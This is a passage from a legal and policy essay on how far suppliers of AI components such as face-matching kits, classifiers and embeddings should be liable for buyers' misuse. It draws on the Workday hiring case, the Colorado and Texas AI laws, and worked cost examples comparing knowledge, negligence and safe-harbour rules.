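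| An employer rejects a candidate because of an emotion score | No | Discrimination and lost wages are not enough |
| Police correctly identify a protester and beat her | Yes | The software worked as intended, so it is hard to call defective |

The last row describes the typical case of repression. Product liability compensates people for harm caused by defective products, but a system for finding dissidents does the most harm when it works as intended. The directive also doesn't cover a system sold only to a police force outside the EU, because the supplier never places it on the EU market.

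Victims of discrimination or unlawful surveillance therefore need other laws. EU data protection law allows compensation for distress, but only from organisations that control or carry out the processing of personal data. These may include a supplier that hosts face matching, but normally not one that sells a kit and never handles the photographs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. It could have helped in discrimination cases, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

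### Workday as the employers' agent

American employment law offers rejected candidates a better route, because it deals with discrimination directly and covers some suppliers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through a screening platform run by the software company Workday. He says he was turned down every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

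Federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability apply to an employer's "agent" as well as to the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent to proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional role in hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. A company that sells a spreadsheet program is not an agent merely because an employer uses the program to filter out applicants over 40.

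The claims of intentional discrimination failed, which left claims of disparate impact. These concern a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended or knew. Suppose a screening tool forwards 100 of 200 white applicants (50%) and 60 of 200 Black applicants (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, well under the 0.8 that American agencies have long used as a rough warning level. The defendant can still win a race claim by showing that the screening is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the applicants identify an equally effective method that discriminates less.

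An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its scores. *Algorithm as Agent*, by the legal scholar Chang, argues that employers keep enough control if they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Almost every customer of a hosted service can do these things, so treating such control as sufficient would make far too many suppliers agents. Chang's other test, how much weight the software has in the decision, is more useful. A tool whose recommendations recruiters almost never override has as much weight as one that rejects applicants automatically.

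By that test, the supplier of a text embedding inside a screening product is probably not an agent. The employer delegated the screening to the integrator, and the embedding only measures how alike two documents are. The supplier of an emotion classifier whose score alone eliminates candidates comes much closer to being an agent. A 2025 California regulation defines an agent as anyone who acts for an employer "directly or indirectly" in a function employers traditionally perform, which gives applicants an argument against suppliers further up the supply chain. Chang concludes that a developer who publishes weights is not an agent when an employer downloads and runs them, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

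In January 2026 applicants sued the recruitment software company Eightfold on a different theory, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers and lenders. Chang suggests that the applicants' lawyers avoided the agency theory because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters. The Act requires the companies it covers to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, so they can be liable for careless methods even if they never learned of an error.

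The Workday case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the claim to features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

A June 2026 ruling is more important for suppliers. Workday argued that its liability as an agent under California law must depend on its customers' liability. Judge Lin disagreed, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated conduct (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also held that applicants outside California can rely on the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

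The same ruling let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs of illness, such as gaps in work history. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and makes no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This reply answers a claim of deliberate discrimination better than one of disparate impact, because software can treat an unbroken work history as a qualification and still exclude people who have been ill.

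In July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring age-based disparate-impact claims (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify other nationwide classes. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

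Workday also points out that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The comparison would have to show how often each age group succeeded with and without the feature. But the applicants have to prove their case and may struggle to do so without data on age. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

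### Colorado and Texas

Two states have written rules for AI developers based on opposite ideas of fault. Colorado's 2024 act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a home, to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The duty covered known and reasonably foreseeable risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", but not risks from uses the developer had neither intended nor agreed to.

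That duty never took effect. Colorado first postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but still requires developers to give the organisations that use their systems documentation on matters such as intended uses, training data and known limitations. Suppliers owe integrators similar information under the EU AI Act.

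The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A developer also has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. A supplier that is 95% sure a landlord will use its classifier to turn away Black tenants, but wants only the licence fee, could therefore argue that it lacked the intent and that the landlord did the discriminating.

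Suppose a supplier sells a tenant-screening classifier without testing it for racial bias, and the classifier scores Black applicants unfairly low. Under Colorado's original act, the missing test would have been strong evidence that the supplier had not taken reasonable care. Colorado's new law requires the supplier to disclose known limitations, which would not include a flaw it never looked for. Under the Texas act, the supplier has broken no rule unless it meant to discriminate.

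The rejected tenants could not sue under either state's AI law, because only the state attorney general can enforce it. They would have to sue under ordinary discrimination law and argue, as Mobley does, that the supplier took part in the decision.

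## Which standard the law should set

The Texas act and Colorado's original act set different standards. The choice between such standards determines who pays after a misuse and influences how much suppliers try to find out before a sale. A supplier has little reason to ask customers questions if it is liable only for misuse it knew about, but it may turn away honest customers to protect itself if it is liable for misuse it should have discovered.

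### What a knowledge rule protects

A rule of actual knowledge would let the supplier of the face-embedding kit sell to any integrator until it learned of misuse. The supplier would not have to predict how many searches a court would later consider enough. Makers of phone locks could buy the kit without disclosing their own customers, and a university laboratory could share a model without investigating everyone who asked for it.

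The case for this protection is strongest for general-purpose technology. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States noted that copyright holders had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Each notice gave an internet address that someone had used to share music illegally, but a whole household, coffee shop or dormitory may use one address, so Cox could not tell which person was responsible. The Court also relied on its 1984 decision about the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to pirate programmes but also to record them and watch them later.

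Face matching also has many lawful uses, but that argument weakens as the harm grows. It may be reasonable to tolerate some music piracy to keep households online, but ethnic profiling is a very serious harm to accept for the sake of convenient phone locks. A duty to check buyers would also stop only particular sales and leave the product on the market.

A knowledge rule is less certain than it looks, because accusers must search a company's messages for proof of what its staff believed, and American courts disagree about whether to combine what several employees knew. A more serious objection is that the rule rewards companies for staying ignorant. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani 2002), a law article on internet companies' liability for their users, gives the example of eBay, which reportedly chose in 1999 not to screen listings before they appeared because finding illegal ones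 could have made it liable.

### The price of looking

Suppose a sale earns the supplier $200,000, and there is a 5% chance that the buyer will misuse the component and cause $10 million of harm. For $20,000, the supplier can run a check that always detects planned misuse, and it refuses the sale if the check finds any.

If the supplier pays only for misuse it knew about, selling without a check earns $200,000. Checking earns less on average:

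0.95 × $200,000 − $20,000 = $170,000

Of the $30,000 difference, $20,000 is the cost of the check and $10,000 is lost sales. Even a free check would leave the supplier $10,000 worse off, so paying for suppliers' checks would not be enough to get suppliers to run them.

Now suppose that the supplier is liable for negligence and that any careful supplier would have made the check. Selling without it then loses money on average:

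$200,000 − 0.05 × $10,000,000 = −$300,000

Checking still earns $170,000, so the supplier is $470,000 better off if it checks.

This result assumes that victims can sue and collect. If they win full compensation in fewer than 6% of cases, the supplier's expected payments fall below $30,000 and it saves money by not checking. Victims of a foreign police force could easily win less often than that. A small supplier with only $500,000 to lose would also skip the check, since a 5% chance of losing everything costs it $25,000 on average. A regulator could give these suppliers a reason to check by fining those that skip a required check, whether or not misuse follows. Hamdani compares such rules to those for alcohol sellers, who must ask for proof of age and can face a penalty even if the customer turns out to be an adult.

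### Suppliers that never suspect

A rule of willful blindness prevents the most obvious evasion, in which a manager who puts the chance of misuse at 80% leaves the human rights group's email unopened. It demands almost nothing of suppliers with no such suspicion. But in the example above, a supplier that has not investigated puts the chance at only 5%, far below the high probability the rule requires, so it still earns $200,000 by selling without a check. The rule even gives suppliers a reason to avoid cheap early screening, because a warning sign could raise their suspicion to the level at which liability begins.

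Without meaning to, many engineers may fail to suspect a customer of misuse. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Participants generally acknowledged possible harms but thought that dealing with them was the job of someone else, usually someone outside their own team.

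Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Those who built the most general tools felt least responsible. One compared himself to a supplier of pipe-making equipment that a buyer uses to produce gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components left the problem of bias to the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead at a company serving the defence industry was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

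The study can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men. They also didn't measure whether the engineers' beliefs led to misuse. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of why people can't hold anyone accountable for AI, likewise points to supply chains that cross company boundaries, but it isn't fully independent support because it cites these interviews as evidence.

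The interviews describe a kind of engineer whom a willful blindness standard would not cover, one who accepts that face matching can be abused but has no belief about whether a particular buyer will abuse it. A duty of diligence would require the company to make someone responsible for assessing that buyer.

A supplier could still assign the assessment to the wrong person. Some participants said contractors completed their companies' ethics documents, and a user experience researcher thought someone like him, who talked to customers, might be better placed than an engineer to do an assessment. A useful duty would therefore require suppliers to involve the staff who deal with buyers and someone with the authority to refuse a sale.

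### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the $20,000 check catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers, and the supplier refuses to sell to anyone flagged. Of 1,000 prospective buyers, 50 intend misuse, and the check flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 honest buyers. The supplier makes 865 sales and earns an average of 0.865 × $200,000 − $20,000 = $153,000 per prospective buyer. The 10 misusers the check misses cause an average of $100,000 of harm per prospective buyer.

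| Rule | No check | Perfect check | Imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $200,000 | $170,000 | $153,000 |
| Willful blindness | $200,000 | $170,000 | $153,000 |
| Negligence | −$300,000 | $170,000 | $153,000 |
| Liability without fault | −$300,000 | $170,000 | $53,000 |

Under a rule of knowledge or willful blindness, the supplier could also make the imperfect check and still sell to the flagged buyers. Only 40 of the 135 flagged buyers (30%) intend misuse, so a flag alone doesn't prove that the supplier knew a buyer intended misuse or was aware of a high probability of it.

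The same calculation applies to a negligence rule. If we count only the supplier's earnings and the victims' losses, the imperfect check is worth making when more than about one buyer in 200 intends misuse. Below that level, the check and the lost sales cost more than the harm the check prevents, so the rule should not require it. For example, a court should not expect this check from the supplier of an embedding model that sorts equipment manuals.

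These totals leave out what honest buyers lose when a supplier refuses to sell to them. Hamdani's central argument in the 2002 article is that an intermediary receives only part of the benefit of its users' activity, so it will block too much if it has to pay for all the harm. After the rock group Metallica sued Yale University in 2000 over students' use of the music-sharing service Napster, Yale promptly blocked the service.

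A component supplier could react the same way. Suppose a smaller licence earns it $50,000 and is worth $300,000 to an honest buyer. A buyer that passes the imperfect check still has a 10 in 865 chance of being a misuser, so the expected harm is about $116,000. A supplier liable without fault would refuse the sale, even though the buyer's expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the supplier could sell because it has already made the required check.

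The supplier could instead raise its price to cover the risk, but Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that higher prices may drive out only law-abiding clients. A police unit intent on repression may pay the higher price, while a phone maker can switch to a cheaper model.

### Who bears the cost of diligence

Besides false alarms, honest buyers may be harmed when suppliers refuse to sell to them rather than check them. A $20,000 check takes a tenth of the revenue from a $200,000 sale but all of it from a $20,000 sale, so suppliers may refuse small buyers. They may also refuse all buyers in countries where records are hard to read or find, which would exclude a hospital along with an abusive police force.

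Checks can also intrude on customers. *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must enforce rules against their business partners by writing inspection rights into contracts and pressuring or punishing violators. The article considers such enforcement a promising tool for regulators with few resources but warns that poor design would create "unaccountable authority". A supplier that inspects the photographs in a customer's gallery could itself invade people's privacy. It can often learn enough by asking specific questions about end use. The law could also entitle a refused buyer to reasons and a second review.

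Large suppliers have an advantage because they can spread the cost of a compliance department over many sales, but weak duties can favour them too. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains grew without shared planning, and that the resulting assumptions of minimal responsibility benefit powerful participants and put others at risk. A short official list of checks and a shared database of public reports would help small suppliers more than removing the duty for everyone.

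### Is the supplier the right gatekeeper?

These costs raise the question of why the supplier should pay for someone else's wrong. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers, for example, can refuse to help a client commit fraud. Such liability supplements the punishment of the wrongdoers.

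That supplement is most valuable when victims cannot sue the wrongdoer. People tortured by a foreign police unit may have no court in which to sue it, whereas a rejected job applicant can usually sue the employer. The case for making suppliers investigate their buyers is therefore stronger for exports to security forces than for ordinary hiring software, although applicants may still need the supplier's help to prove how the software works.

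A gatekeeper must also be able to withhold something the buyer can't easily get elsewhere. Refusing to supply a general face model achieves little if the police unit can get an equally good one from another source. If the supplier refuses to build a detector for one minority, however, the unit has to find other engineers and labelled photographs.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) doubts that lawmakers can easily justify such regimes, because they must show that combining gatekeeper liability with direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Invented figures like those above can't establish this for face models, but they suggest starting with components for which misuse is fairly likely, the harm is grave and a check is cheap.

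### Scaling the duty

The law could vary a supplier's duty with the component's risk and with how much the supplier can see of how its component is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a similar approach. American defamation law already sets different standards for different parties, as Hamdani pointed out in a 2002 article. A telephone company is not liable for what callers say, a bookshop is liable only if it knows that a publication is defamatory, and a publisher is liable regardless of what it knew.

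A scale for classifiers and embeddings might look like this:

| What the supplier provides | Before supply | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General face model, openly published | Assess likely misuse and document the decision to publish | Respond to reports; correct or withdraw the original |
| General face-matching kit | Screen the buyer and resolve red flags | Respond to reports; withhold updates from abusers |
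| Hosted face matching | Do the same and ask about the end use | Look for unexpected changes in use; suspend abusers |
| Custom detector for one minority | Investigate every buyer fully, and refuse any without a convincing benign use | Audit use regularly |

The main danger is that suppliers will choose to see less of how their components are used so that they have fewer duties. A company could replace its hosted service with a kit that customers run themselves, or promise customers never to look at its logs. The law should therefore consider what the supplier could reasonably have arranged to see. It would also need to allow for good reasons to see less, such as a hospital's need to keep patients' photographs on its own servers.

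### Knowledge after notice

Another middle course is to presume that a supplier knows of a misuse once it receives a credible report. Leaving the email unopened would no longer protect the supplier of the kit, but it would not have to investigate every buyer in advance. It could rebut the presumption by showing that it had investigated and found the report wrong, which would protect it from false reports by competitors.

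Such a rule works best for hosted services. Suppose half of the $10 million of harm would occur after an outsider could have warned the supplier, and the supplier can then stop the misuse. The rule could prevent up to 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000 of harm per sale on average. It would not prevent the other half, and it depends on outsiders discovering a police system that may be secret.

The dispute between Sony and Cox shows that lawmakers would have to define what a report of misuse must contain and how a supplier must respond. An internet address did not identify who had infringed, so a report about a classifier should name the deployer, the component and the alleged misuse, and give some evidence. Sony complained that Cox had ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had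 stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A rule that required only "appropriate action" would invite the same argument over whether suppliers of face matching had done enough.

### Safe harbours and their opposite

A safe harbour protects a supplier that carries out and documents specified checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one for exporters in 2004. It gives suppliers much of the certainty of a knowledge rule and protects them from judges who find warning signs obvious in hindsight. Its weakness is that suppliers may do only the specified checks, even when something else looks wrong. They should lose the protection if they knew of the misuse or ignored a warning sign that the checks revealed.

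A safe harbour also works only if companies would face a real risk of liability without it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet companies from some copyright claims if they meet conditions such as having a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), Justice Sotomayor objected in *Cox* that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability and so have little reason to meet the conditions. The National Law Review reports that Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. A safe harbour for component suppliers would likewise do nothing under a pure knowledge rule, because a supplier that doesn't check is already safe from liability.

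Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) proposed the reverse for securities fraud. Gatekeepers could not avoid liability by showing they had been diligent, but they could limit it to a percentage of the damages that they disclosed in advance. Courts would not have to decide how much checking was enough. In the example with the imperfect check, checking would be worthwhile for a supplier that had to pay more than about 12% of the harm.

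Partnoy's proposal would work poorly for surveillance. Investors can avoid a company whose gatekeepers accept too little liability, but people whose faces the police search have no part in the sale, so the law would have to set the percentage. Gatekeepers under the proposal also pay a share of what the main wrongdoer owes under a settlement or judgment, so a supplier would owe nothing where nobody can sue the police unit.

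In the 2002 article, Hamdani proposes combining a knowledge rule with specific monitoring duties that a regulator sets. For components, this is more promising than either a pure knowledge rule or an open-ended negligence rule. All suppliers would be liable for knowingly assisting abuse, and those that sell face matching or similar components would also have to make the checks on the regulator's list. Courts can adapt a negligence rule to unusual facts, but only after the harm. A regulator can tell suppliers beforehand what to do, though it would have to keep the list current.

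### Whether open publication should change the duty

Developers who publish a face model rarely learn who uses it, so a standard of knowledge or willful blindness would not make most of them liable. A reasonable diligence standard could apply to the decision to publish but not to each later download. Under a notice standard, developers would learn of misuse too late to recall the copies.

Liability without fault would be especially harmful here, because the developer of a free model receives almost none of its benefits. Suppose 100,000 people each gain $100 from a model, and there is a 5% chance of one misuse that causes $10 million of harm. The benefits total $10 million, and the expected harm is $500,000. A developer liable without fault would earn nothing and expect to pay the $500,000, so it would keep the model private.

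A complete exemption for published weights would let a company avoid checking its buyers by publishing the weights and earning its money from installation and support. The company should still have to run the usual checks on customers who pay for that help, since it knows who they are and can refuse them.

Openness should therefore change what the duty requires without removing it. Before release, the developer can consider how serious the likely misuse is, whether equally good models are already available and which parts to include. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that his team had removed tools that made it too easy to turn face detection, which only finds faces, into face recognition. He accepted that others could still train a recognition model, but they would have to do more of the work themselves. Another participant preferred to require an email address for downloads so that the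 company could contact its users. A developer of a general face model could reasonably take such steps and still publish, but publishing a ready-made model for detecting members of one minority would be hard to defend.
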